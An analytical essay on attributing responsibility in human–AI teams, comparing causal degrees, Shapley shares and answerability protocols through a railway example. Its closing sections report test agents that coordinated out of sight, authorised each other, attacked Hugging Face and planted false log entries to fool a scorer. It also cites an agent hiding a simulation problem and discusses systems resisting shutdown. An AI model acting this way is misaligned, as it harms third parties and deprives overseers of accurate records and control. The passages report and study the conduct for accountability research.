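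An agent should not escape its share of accountability just because another agent's fault took effect sooner. Someone might object that the traveller died of thirst, so only the enemy who emptied the canteen killed him. Baier and colleagues discuss the same dispute using two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Halpern and Pearl's theory makes Suzy the only cause, because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's stone had still missed. Baier and colleagues reply that nobody decided that Billy's stone would miss. They argue that if two assassins shot a man at the same moment, both would be responsible whichever bullet got there first. Their view is better for accountability, though an engineer may still need to know which of two faults took effect.

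### How many changes it would have taken

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility for each cause:

degree = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for this agent's act to decide the outcome. In the canteen case, k is 1 for both enemies, so each has a degree of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have had to switch before one person's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

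In failure A, all three agents did nothing. The drone's report would have stopped the train if either the controller or the planning agent had also given the order, and either order would have stopped it if the drone had reported. Each agent therefore has a degree of 1/2. In failure B, the drone reported, and either order alone would have stopped the train. The controller and the planning agent therefore each have a degree of 1, and the drone has a degree of 0.

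These degrees add up to 1½ in failure A and 2 in failure B, so they are not shares of a whole. Two agents can both have a degree of 1 when either could have prevented the accident alone. Baier and colleagues note that Chockler and Halpern designed the degree to be comparable between models, so an investigator could use it to compare the controller's part in two different accidents. A disadvantage is that the drone gets the same degree as the others in failure A, even though no pair could have stopped the train without it.

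Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, call this approach event-oriented because it treats an agent's decision as an event like any other, so a jammed signal could also have a degree of responsibility. They contrast it with agent-oriented approaches, which start from what groups of agents can do and can also include what they know.

### Each member's average contribution

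The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, does distinguish the drone. The agents can join a team one at a time, in any order. In each possible order, one agent turns a team that cannot ensure a stop into one that can. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which it does this.

| Order of joining | Who makes the stop possible |
|---|---|
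| Drone, controller, planning agent | Controller |
| Drone, planning agent, controller | Planning agent |
| Controller, drone, planning agent | Drone |
| Controller, planning agent, drone | Drone |
| Planning agent, drone, controller | Drone |
| Planning agent, controller, drone | Drone |

The drone's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. If the company moves the planning agent to another group, so that it can no longer receive the drone's report, only the drone and the controller together can ensure a stop. Whichever of them joins later makes it possible to ensure the stop, so the drone and the controller each have a share of 1/2 and the planning agent has 0.

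The general formula does the same calculation for groups of any size and for outcomes with any value:

share(i) = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every group J that does not contain agent i. The number of agents is n, and v(J) is what group J can achieve. On the railway, v(J) is 1 if group J can ensure a stop and 0 otherwise.

The shares so far describe power at the start of the night, before anyone has acted. Baier and colleagues call this forward responsibility. A group has it if the group can avoid the outcome whatever the others do, and no smaller group can. The shares are therefore the same for failures A and B, while the causal degree differs because it measures each agent's part in what happened.

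The Shapley value can also measure that part if v is based on causal backward responsibility. In failure B either order would have stopped the train, so the controller and the planning agent get 1/2 each and the drone gets nothing. In failure A the shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, provided the other two would have stayed silent even if the drone had reported. If both would have responded to a report, the drone alone could have changed the outcome, so its share is 1.

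An example by Baier and colleagues has the same feature. Three people are injured in a car accident, four bystanders arrive one after another, and each bystander can help one victim. Only the first bystander helps. If the other three would not have helped whatever anyone else did, each gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third gets 2/3 and the second and fourth get 1/6 each, because the third could have saved both remaining victims by helping one. To calculate such shares, an investigator has to find out what people would have done, which a log of what they did may not show.

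### Shares for the teams that held the task

None of these calculations takes into account who had the task. The planning agent gets 1/6 for failure A and up to a full degree of 1 for failure B, although nobody had asked it to do anything. Yazdanpanah and colleagues avoid this by starting from the teams that their logical test has found accountable:

1. Count the accountable teams. If there are k of them, give each one 1/k.
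2. Divide each team's portion equally among its members.
3. Add up what each agent receives from all its teams.

In the vaccination example, six units of vaccine are needed, and three agents can deliver five, three and two units respectively. The task is assigned to two teams, one made up of the first and second agents and the other of the first and third. If the vaccine does not arrive, each team receives 1/2 of the accountability, which its two members share equally. The first agent therefore gets 1/4 from each team, for a total of 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each. The second agent's greater capacity does not increase its share, because the second and third agents each had to supply only the one unit that the first could not.

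On the railway there is one accountable team, so the drone and the controller get 1/2 each and the planning agent gets 0.

| Measure | Failure A: drone, controller, planning agent | Failure B: drone, controller, planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal degree | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value, power at the start | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Shapley value, part in the event | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
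| Equal division within accountable teams | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The bottom row depends on how the manager allocates the task. If the manager had given it to two teams, the drone with the controller and the drone with the planning agent, the drone's share would have been 1/2 and the other two would have had 1/4 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that these shares are also Shapley values, but the game is different from the one that gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their method treats each team as accounting for half of the failure, whereas in the other game one able team is enough to prevent the failure and a second adds nothing.

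Shapley values are much easier to compute in the simpler game. Twenty agents form more than a million possible groups, and the ordinary Shapley formula includes all of them. The method of Yazdanpanah and colleagues needs only the list of accountable teams, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of that list and the size of the teams. The same step would work with a team-level test for agents with imperfect information.

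The shares will be different if an investigator forgets to remove the larger teams from the algorithm's list. For example, if the manager had given the task to the drone and the controller, with all three agents as a backup team, leaving the backup team on the list would give the planning agent a share of 1/6 instead of nothing.

The proof of fairness covers four properties: the shares add up to 1, agents in the same position get equal shares, agents outside every accountable team get 0, and an agent's share for a project is the average of its shares for the tasks. The paper's formal statement of equal treatment is too broad, because it requires equal shares for two agents whenever every accountable team that contains one also contains the other. It should also require the reverse. In the vaccination example, every team with the second agent also contains the first, yet their shares are 1/4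 and 1/2.

Fairness in this sense also depends little on what each member did. In failure B the drone reported on time and still receives half the accountability, as it does in failure A. An equal division is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which member failed, but it should be dropped if a log shows who did.

### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it knowingly

Baier and colleagues distinguish causal from strategic backward responsibility. A group has the strategic kind if, at some point in the actual course of events, it had a plan that would have avoided the outcome in every situation it could not tell apart from the real one. Again, the condition must not hold for any smaller group.

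Their firing squad example shows the difference between causal and strategic responsibility. Ten marksmen know that one of their rifles contains a live bullet, but not which one. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility, since the other nine could not have saved the prisoner by holding their fire. Each marksman has 1/10 of the strategic responsibility, because only all ten together could have been sure of saving him.

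The requirement to consider every indistinguishable situation is stricter than in the 2019 definition by Yazdanpanah and colleagues, where a plan had only to work from the actual state. Baier and colleagues object that under the older definition, an agent could be responsible in one course of events and not in another even though it had acted in the same way on the same knowledge. They also prove two results that connect their own definitions:

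- Any group with strategic responsibility contains a group with causal responsibility, provided that the same strategies and events are under consideration.
- If no agent forgets what it has seen and done, a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends badly, and no smaller group does.

The railway example illustrates the second result. The controller alone has strategic responsibility for failure B but not for failure A. The drone and the controller together contain a responsible group in both cases, so they have forward responsibility. A designer would find the same groups by studying every possible accident as by studying the plan.

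The division of responsibility can depend on what each member knows. Suppose that in failure B the drone's report reached the train but not the controller or the planning agent, who are left with the blank screen, which looks the same whether or not the line is clear. Causal responsibility does not change, because either order would still have stopped the train. Strategically, neither the controller nor the planning agent is responsible alone, since any plan to stop this train would also have stopped trains that should run. The responsible groups are now the drone with the controller and the drone with the planning agent, so the drone's share is 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each.

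The drone thus gets a two-thirds share even though it did everything right. This happens because Baier and colleagues assume that members of a group share what they know, and the drone knew about the obstruction. But the broken connection stopped the members from sharing that knowledge. Before dividing accountability, an investigator should remove the groups whose members could not communicate. In this variant that removes every group, so the investigator should next question whoever maintained the connection.

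An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a particular group is responsible in any of the three senses. Exact individual shares are harder to compute because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent.

### When the outcome depends on chance

Under the logical test, the drone and the controller were no longer accountable once the radio lost one report in ten, because they could not be certain of stopping the train. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces certainty with probabilities. It models the team as a stochastic game, in which actions determine the probability of each next state.

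Their basic definition adapts the legal test NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome, and the other members' strategies alone do not. In the canteen example, poisoning the water is enough to guarantee the traveller's death, and so is emptying the canteen, so both enemies are responsible.

Mu and Najib calculate each member's share of accountability with the Shapley formula. They define v(J) as the probability of the bad outcome if the members of J do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars avoid a crash if either one stops.

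| Who behaves as they actually did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither; both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| The first car; the second brakes | 0.6 |
| The second car; the first brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

- First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and nobody has to account for it. If both had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be zero.

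For the railway with the unreliable radio, the same method gives the drone a share of 0.6 and the other two members 0.15 each in failure A, again assuming that the other two would have ignored a report. The remaining 0.1 is due to the radio. Dividing accountability this way is clearly better than excusing the whole team.

The car with the better brakes gets the larger share because it had the better chance of preventing the crash. That is reasonable after one accident, but it would be a poor basis for penalties, because a manufacturer could halve its share by fitting worse brakes. If the first car's brakes had been as bad as the second's, its share would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.32.

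Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the attributable value, that agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and that agents who contribute nothing get nothing. However, an agent's share can fall when a broader outcome replaces a narrower one, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, although they claim it cannot. For example, if the controller and the planning agent both stay silent, each has a share of 1/2 for the outcome "neither gave an order". The outcome "the controller gave no order" is broader, because it includes cases in which the planning agent did give one, but the planning agent's share for it is 0. Mu and Najib assume in their proof that an agent's Shapley value rises whenever v rises for every group, but it depends on the differences in v between groups. The shares are still usable, and 0 is clearly the right share for the planning agent in this example.

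Mu and Najib also add responsibility to a logic for describing stochastic games and show that a computer can check formulas in the extended logic using a polynomial amount of memory. Software agents could then weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur, and the paper shows how to compute strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning alone. Given the result for the brakes, designers should check what such agents would learn to avoid.

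### Risks that come to nothing

The measures so far are not designed for a controller who sleeps through a shift on which no tree falls. The backward-looking ones are meant for accidents that have happened. Forward responsibility needs no accident, but it measures power, so it is the same whether the controller stays awake or falls asleep. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* that agents can also be responsible for creating a risk, as in offences such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

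They describe two forms of this responsibility. An agent may be responsible for not choosing the safest option, or for increasing the risk. In their medical example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. An artificial adviser can choose one of three treatments, which reduce this risk to 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so the adviser would never be responsible under a definition that requires the power to prevent death. Under the safest-option standard, it is responsible if it chooses anything but the treatment that reduces the risk to 10%.

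That standard is too demanding for a car on a motorway. The car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it accelerates, and none if it stops in a car park, so the standard would require it to stop on every journey. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore suggest that in such cases an agent should be responsible only if it increases the risk, as the car would by accelerating.

The two standards can lead to different judgements of the same act. The adviser that picks the 55% treatment has not increased the patient's risk, but has passed over a far safer option. The increased-risk standard also needs a baseline. If the duty manager has always had one controller watching five lines, keeping that arrangement does not increase the risk, however high it already is. The safest-reasonable-option standard is fairer for a manager or designer who had time to compare alternatives,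 while the increased-risk standard suits an operator who has to continue what others have set up.

The paper's logic combines probability, knowledge, time and the abilities of groups. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that its axioms are complete, that a procedure can decide whether any given formula could be true, and that a computer can efficiently check formulas in a given model. These results show that the logic is workable, but they leave open how large a risk must be before anyone should have to account for it.

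### The claim that no fair division is possible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much more pessimistic claim. They say they have proved that once machines in certain teams are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They set four conditions:

- Attributability: only agents whose actions affected the probability of the outcome may receive a share.
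- Foreseeability: an agent's share may not exceed the probability that the agent, given what it knew and did, could have assigned to the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The claim concerns teams with a feedback loop that includes both humans and machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga score a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the machines in such loops, and n the number of agents in the smallest loop. The proof then has three steps:

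1. Nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability condition, the members' shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). By attributability, nobody outside the loop can take the rest.
3. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The original railway has no such loop, because the report and the orders go in one direction. The shared brake would have one if the controller and the planning agent each adjusted to the other's braking. The threshold for this loop (n = 2) would be 0.5. If the planning agent scored 0.8 for its actions and 0.7 for its beliefs, Λ would be 0.56. Neither member could then bear more than 44% of the responsibility, so 12% would be assigned to no one. In one of the paper's own examples, a financial trading system with a smallest loop of three scores 0.621, just below the threshold of 0.667.

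The arithmetic in the last two steps is correct, but the first step is unsound. It infers that an agent with little information about an outcome must give that outcome a low probability. Someone with no information about how a fair coin will land still gives heads a probability of 1/2. The appendix to Tibebu and Shemtaga includes an outcome's initial probability in an intermediate formula, but the final limit omits it.

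The foreseeability condition can also make a legitimate division impossible when no machines are involved, so autonomy is not what determines whether one exists. Suppose a human controller working alone ignores a report on a line where one in ten ignored reports leads to a collision. If there is a collision, the controller may bear at most 10% of the responsibility, and nobody can bear the other 90%. To show that a legitimate division exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. Most accidents violate this assumption because they are unlikely.

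Another gap is that the paper overlooks outsiders who send something into the loop, such as a duty manager who instructs the controller. The proof needs an outcome that no outsider can affect, and the paper argues that every loop produces one. The engineer who set the weights of the shared brake was also outside the loop and had a large effect on the result.

The foreseeability condition most needs weakening. There is no good reason for the probability of an accident to limit an agent's share of responsibility for it. Someone who leaves a loaded gun beside a child can be fully responsible for a shooting even if it was unlikely. A better condition would require that the agent could have foreseen a serious risk, and then allow a share of any size.

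Relaxing completeness could also be reasonable. In the junction example, Mu and Najib leave 0.12 unassigned because the crash might have happened anyway. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version that assigns only a fraction γ of the responsibility, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n without removing it. They regard any unassigned part as a failure of governance. That worry is fair if people blame "the system" to avoid responsibility, but less so if the unassigned part reflects bad luck.

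They also concede that the impossibility disappears if attributability applies to the group instead of to each member. They associate this view with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, and note that courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided. The contradiction arises with or without non-vacuity.

The paper's experiments on 3,000 randomly generated teams do not resolve any of these objections. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the experiments check that the model is internally consistent and do not show that it fits real systems. The threshold also rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so a company could satisfy the conditions by adding eight people to a loop of two, even though that would usually make it harder to find out who was accountable.

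The paper's practical advice is better than its theorem. When a machine and a person continually adapt to each other, neither can easily predict the result. A designer can avoid this problem by making the machine wait until the decision is complete before it reacts to a reviewer's response.

### Design, repair and blame

The Shapley value of power at the start is the one suited to design. The drone's share of 2/3 is a sign that the railway depends too heavily on one component. If there were a second drone that could report just as well, each of the four agents would have a share of 1/4. The share does not measure how likely a component is to fail, so the designer also needs failure rates.

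The causal degree is more useful for repair because it converts easily into the number of changes needed. A degree of 1 means correcting one agent's behaviour would have been enough to prevent the failure. In failure B, an engineer could therefore make the controller respond faster or give the planning agent the task, whichever is cheaper. A degree of 1/2 in failure A means two things had to change. If the drone was faulty and nobody was watching the screen, replacing the drone alone would not have prevented the accident. For near misses, where there is no accident to analyse, the increase in risk is a better guide.

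No single one of these numbers is enough to assign blame. A sensible procedure starts with the team that held the task and excludes any member who did not know about the task or could not have acted. It then holds the conduct of everyone without the task fixed at what it was, and divides the causal shares among the remaining members. In failure B, the controller gets 1 and the drone gets 0. In failure A, they get 1/2 each if the controller would have ignored a report, but the drone gets 1 if the controller and the planning agent would have acted on the report. The drone's share of 0 in failure B assumes that the manager had not also told the drone to make sure the controller acted.

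The result still concerns only what the agents did and could have done. Dastani and Yazdanpanah point out that responsibility may also depend on an agent's motives and the rules that applied to it. They describe a driverless car that hits a pedestrian because its manufacturer designed it to protect its passengers first, and ask, without answering, whether following that preference excuses the car. If the car did what its manufacturer intended, the manufacturer should have to justify the preference, whatever share of responsibility a formula assigns to the car.

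The same caution applies to ignorance. A car whose view was blocked by a building may have been unable to detect a pedestrian, but Dastani and Yazdanpanah suggest asking whether it could have got the information from another vehicle or a camera. On the railway, a controller who saw a blank screen might have telephoned someone near the line. Whether that was reasonable to expect depends on the instructions for the shift and on how often the screen went blank.

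## Keeping records and obtaining an explanation

A controller with a blank screen is partly responsible for explaining whether they should have telephoned someone near the line. This duty to explain, or answerability, covers more than failed tasks. The duty manager may ask about a night on which every train ran safely, and an investigator may question the planning agent's supplier even though the agent had no task.

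*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides the accountability process into three phases, taken from the public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. First, the person or machine under examination reports to a questioner what it did. The two then debate the report, and the questioner can ask for more information. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. A log can help with the first phase, but somebody still has to take part in the other two.

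### Who may ask

In 1987, Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick described four systems of accountability that coexist in public administration. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2021) summarise them in *Accountability and Multiagent Organizations*. The last two columns below are invented and apply the systems to the railway.

| System | Relationship | Who asks about failure B | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
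| Bureaucratic | A superior supervises a subordinate closely or through standard procedures | The duty manager asks the controller why there was no order | New instructions or discipline |
| Legal | An outside lawmaker sets rules that the organisation carries out | The rail regulator asks the company whether it followed the safety rules | A fine or new licence conditions |
| Professional | A skilled employee controls the work, and the manager defers to that expertise | Experienced controllers ask whether their colleague's judgement was sound | Retraining or loss of a certificate |
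| Political | A representative responds to constituents | Passengers ask the transport minister why the line was unsafe | Loss of public support |

The answers can conflict. If the controller waited for a second report because a procedure required it, the duty manager may have no complaint, but other controllers may say that anyone with experience would have stopped the train. An investigator should therefore say which standard a question refers to.

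Machines fit the professional system badly. A manager who cannot check the planning agent's reasoning may defer to it as if it were an expert, but no professional body trained the agent or could withdraw its certificate.

### From taking a role to giving an explanation

An organisation can know who is liable for a failure without knowing whom to ask about it. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio describe a university with 26 departments whose dean is liable for breaches of data-protection law, with fines of up to €20 million. A student complains that a department has exposed private data. The dean can be fined, but does not know what the department checked, whom to ask there, or what authority the dean has to ask. The remedy is for each department to name someone who accepts in advance that the dean may demand proof.

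A group of researchers in Turin has turned this idea into software for organisations of agents. What they call accountability is answerability. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, deal with how an agent joins and accepts goals, and Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, with what happens when a goal fails. Together, their work gives these steps:

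1. The agent takes a role. It must have the abilities that the role requires, and it receives powers to act within the organisation. It has not yet agreed to any particular goal.
2. The organisation proposes a goal, and the agent decides whether to accept. By accepting, it takes responsibility for the goal, and the organisation may legitimately expect it to deliver.
3. An accountability agreement names an account-giver, who must explain, and an account-taker, who may ask. It also states the subject, the conditions for a request and the information that the explanation must contain.
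4. When the conditions hold, the account-taker may request an explanation.
5. The account-giver provides it. If other agents did part of the work, the account-giver can first ask them for explanations of their parts.
6. An agent with a "treatment task" uses the explanation to deal with the problem.

The second step fixes a weakness in JaCaMo, a platform that runs organisations described in the MOISE family of models. An agent that takes a role in JaCaMo does not know every goal it may later receive, so the organisation can assign it a goal it has no plan for. If the agent then fails, it is hard to hold either of them responsible, because the agent never claimed it could achieve the goal and the organisation could not look inside the agent to check.

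A controller cannot negotiate over each fallen tree, but can accept, when signing on for the shift, the task of stopping trains. If the company had added a sixth line to watch, the controller could refuse the task then, and the duty manager would have a record of the warning.

Knowing what each agent accepted is not always enough to decide who is at fault. In an example from the 2018 paper, Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in some walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses a dark filler, which nobody had told him to avoid, and Alice now needs twice as much paint as she expected. A program that looked only at the agreements would find that Alice had failed to deliver. The debate matters because a fair judgement also requires knowing what each of them assumed about the other's work.

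### Using the explanation when a goal fails

In the 2021 notation, AA(x, y, r, u) means that agent y may ask agent x to explain process u once condition r holds. Agent x must also be able to explain it, either because it did the work or because it can get the facts from those who did. The railway needs two agreements:

```
Plan:  report · order        (first the report, then the order)

AA(controller, duty-manager, no-order, report · order)
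AA(drone, controller, true, report)
```

The "no-order" event occurs when the controller's time to give the order runs out. The duty manager may then ask the controller about the whole plan. The controller knows about the order but not what the drone detected, so the second agreement lets the controller question the drone at any time.

An explanation is formally a sequence of relevant events. It proves a failure if those events make it impossible to complete the plan. The single event "no-report" proves failure A, and the sequence "report, no-order" proves failure B. These explanations distinguish the two failures, although the logical test for teams gave the same result for both.

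The condition needs careful wording. If the duty manager could ask only after "report · no-order", a missing report would cancel the agreement, because that condition could never be met. The manager would then have no right to question the controller about failure A.

To recover from a failure, a designer adds an alternative to the plan:

```
(report · order) ∨ (report · no-order · backup-order)
```

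In the second half, a backup order follows if the drone reports and the controller gives no order. Baldoni and colleagues prove that a plan extended in this way can still end acceptably after the failure, provided the recovery takes place. Somebody, such as the planning agent, has to be responsible for the recovery.

The proof does not guarantee that the explanation will arrive. A controller who has fallen asleep cannot say that there was no order, so the planning agent should get this information from the system that receives the orders. Even then, when a train is approaching, starting a countdown at the drone's report is safer than sending a request and waiting for a reply.

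The protocol works better for slower problems. In the Turin group's parcel example, a truck arrives late because a road is closed. The planner asks for the reason and a list of closed roads, which it would not learn by punishing the truck. It then updates its map so that the next truck takes another route.

The JaCaMo extension also lets agents mark a goal as failed or released. A failed goal blocks the rest of the plan. A released goal is no longer necessary, usually because another agent has dealt with the problem, so the plan can continue. If the planning agent's backup order stopped the train, the system could release the controller's goal. An investigator should not treat that release as excusing the controller, who still gave no order.

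### Answering without fear of punishment

Agents in the Turin protocol explain what a designer has arranged for them to explain. Cranefield and Oren have the broader aim of building agents that can work out their own obligations in an open system, where participants come and go. Such an agent would have to decide which information to keep in case someone asks, when to demand an explanation from another agent, and how to use the answer to improve. Their paper presents a research agenda, so it is not yet known whether agents can do this reliably.

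They also expect sanctions to help, because they think a rational agent will try to avoid punishment by prioritising the tasks it must answer for. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this mechanism does not carry over from people to present-day AI systems. He imagines an agent trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen the error tolerance, so that the simulation finishes but hides a real problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. Engineers may later retrain, restrict or shut down the agent, but it has no personal stake in avoiding this when it chooses the shortcut.

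Better prediction would not change this. An agent might foresee that the shortcut will hide a problem and still take it if it gets enough reward for finishing the job.

DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might care about staying in operation, but thinks this could make them more dangerous, because they may resist shutdown or conceal their defects. He partly agrees with the argument that holding companies liable is enough, as with autopilots and medical devices, but liability often takes effect only after the harm. Companies therefore have to turn it into controls that work before an agent acts. In particular, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

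DeBardeleben and the supporters of sanctions disagree less than they seem to. A designer can include a penalty in an agent's objective, and the agent may then avoid the penalised behaviour. This is a way of programming or training the agent, and it works only as well as the designer has specified the penalty. A company's announcement that it will investigate accidents is not, by itself, a reason to expect an agent to be careful.

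His argument also does not affect most of answerability. A drone can report what its camera detected without fearing anything. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people may expect after a failure: correcting the error, compensation, sanctions, and measures to prevent a repetition. On the railway, sanctioning the drone itself would be pointless, but engineers can correct its software, the company can compensate injured passengers, and the duty manager can change the staffing.

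The Turin group reaches a similar conclusion about sanctions for another reason. An agent may have failed because it lacked the ability, or because a fallen tree blocked its only route, and a penalty would not fix either problem.

### Which records settle failure B

The earlier steps of an investigation need five kinds of record. An explanation given after an accident can add to these records, but an investigator also needs them to check the explanation.

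| Record | What to keep | Use in failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Role changes | Who held each role, with start and end times | Identifies the controller on duty |
| Delegations | Each task, its limits, and whether the delegate accepted it | Shows that the controller held the order and could not pass it on |
| Handovers | When control or a task changed hands, what information went with it, and who confirmed receipt | Matters only if there was a handover shortly before the report |
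| Available information | What reached each agent, and when | Shows whether the controller received the report |
| Commands | Orders, overrides and changes of settings, with the sender and time | Shows that neither the controller nor the planning agent gave the order |

The delegation and command records show that the controller was required to give the order and did not. To decide whether the controller is to blame, the investigator also needs the record of available information.

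Suppose the drone sent its report at 02.10.00 and the controller's screen displayed it one second later. The controller had 20 seconds to respond but had given no order by 02.10.21. Unless something made it impossible to respond, the controller is to blame. If the display log contains no report, the investigator should look at the connection instead. The drone's log would be the same in both cases, so a company that records only what agents send cannot tell them apart.

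A report on a screen does not prove that anyone noticed it. The controller may have been dealing with an emergency on another line, or the drone may have raised ten false alarms that night. An investigator can confirm these circumstances from the display and command logs, but may not think to look for them until the controller gives an explanation.

Failure A also requires evidence of whether the controller and the planning agent would have responded to a report, because each agent's share depends on this. Engineers can repeat the situation with the planning agent if they have kept the exact software version and settings. They cannot do this with the controller, although the controller's responses to earlier alarms may give some indication.

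The clocks must also agree. If the drone's clock is 30 seconds fast, a timely order may appear before the report in the logs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes related duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and on their deployers, meaning the organisations that use them:

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
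| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

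The original dates were 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own EU safety rules. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The railway may not fall directly under these articles, because the Act leaves much of the regulation of trains and drones to separate safety laws. A company that followed the articles anyway would still lack some of the evidence it needs. Article 12 covers events that the AI system records, but it does not specifically require a record of who delegated a task to whom, or of what appeared on a controller's screen. For remote biometric identification, it does require logs to identify the people who verified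 a result. The railway would benefit from a similar rule requiring logs to identify whoever receives an alarm.

Article 26 requires someone to choose the overseer, but even a fully qualified overseer may have too little time to act. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since the Florida jury gave its verdict on Tesla's Autopilot more than six years after the crash.

### A team that nobody had designed

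Good records of an intended organisation can mislead an investigator if the agents have formed a different one. This happened in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests of its models' cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company allows agents to delegate and communicate in some tests, but these agents found their own way to do so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives most of the figures below.

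| | Intended organisation | Actual organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Each agent isolated from the others | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, with over 70,000 messages and files |
| Tasks | Each agent works on its own test task | Large joint projects; about 700 agents took part in the attack |
| Roles | No roles in relation to other agents | Coordinators, recruiters and specialists |
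| Delegation | None between agents | One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed work on |

While it was active, that coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed their own rules for asking others to wait, stop or leave a shared resource alone, but did not always follow them.

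The agents gave each other authority that nobody had given them. According to OpenAI, one agent doubted whether it was allowed to act against Hugging Face and paused. Another agent told it to go ahead, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Under Norman and Reed's account of delegation, the message would have created no commitment, because the sender had no authority over the recipient. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, while some agents declined to take part.

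In the railway game, moving the planning agent out of the watch group removed its ability to respond to the drone, but this conclusion holds only if the separation works. METR found that agents together reached milestones that even very long-running individual agents probably could not have. An investigator who relied on the intended organisation would therefore have underestimated what the agents could do.

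METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it analysed. The false entries it noticed were all small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others. The entries were meant to mislead the automated scorer, which the agents wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. This casts doubt on Cranefield and Oren's claim that rational artificial agents should avoid the distracting side effects that scrutiny has on people. An agent that expects someone to check its records may put effort into the records instead of the task. A company should therefore keep its logs where the agents cannot change them, and compare them with logs from other systems.

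### Who explained what to whom

Some people at OpenAI knew about parts of the problem before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as internet access that the tests did not allow.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to one of the tests and to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
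- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the message board or did not understand its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

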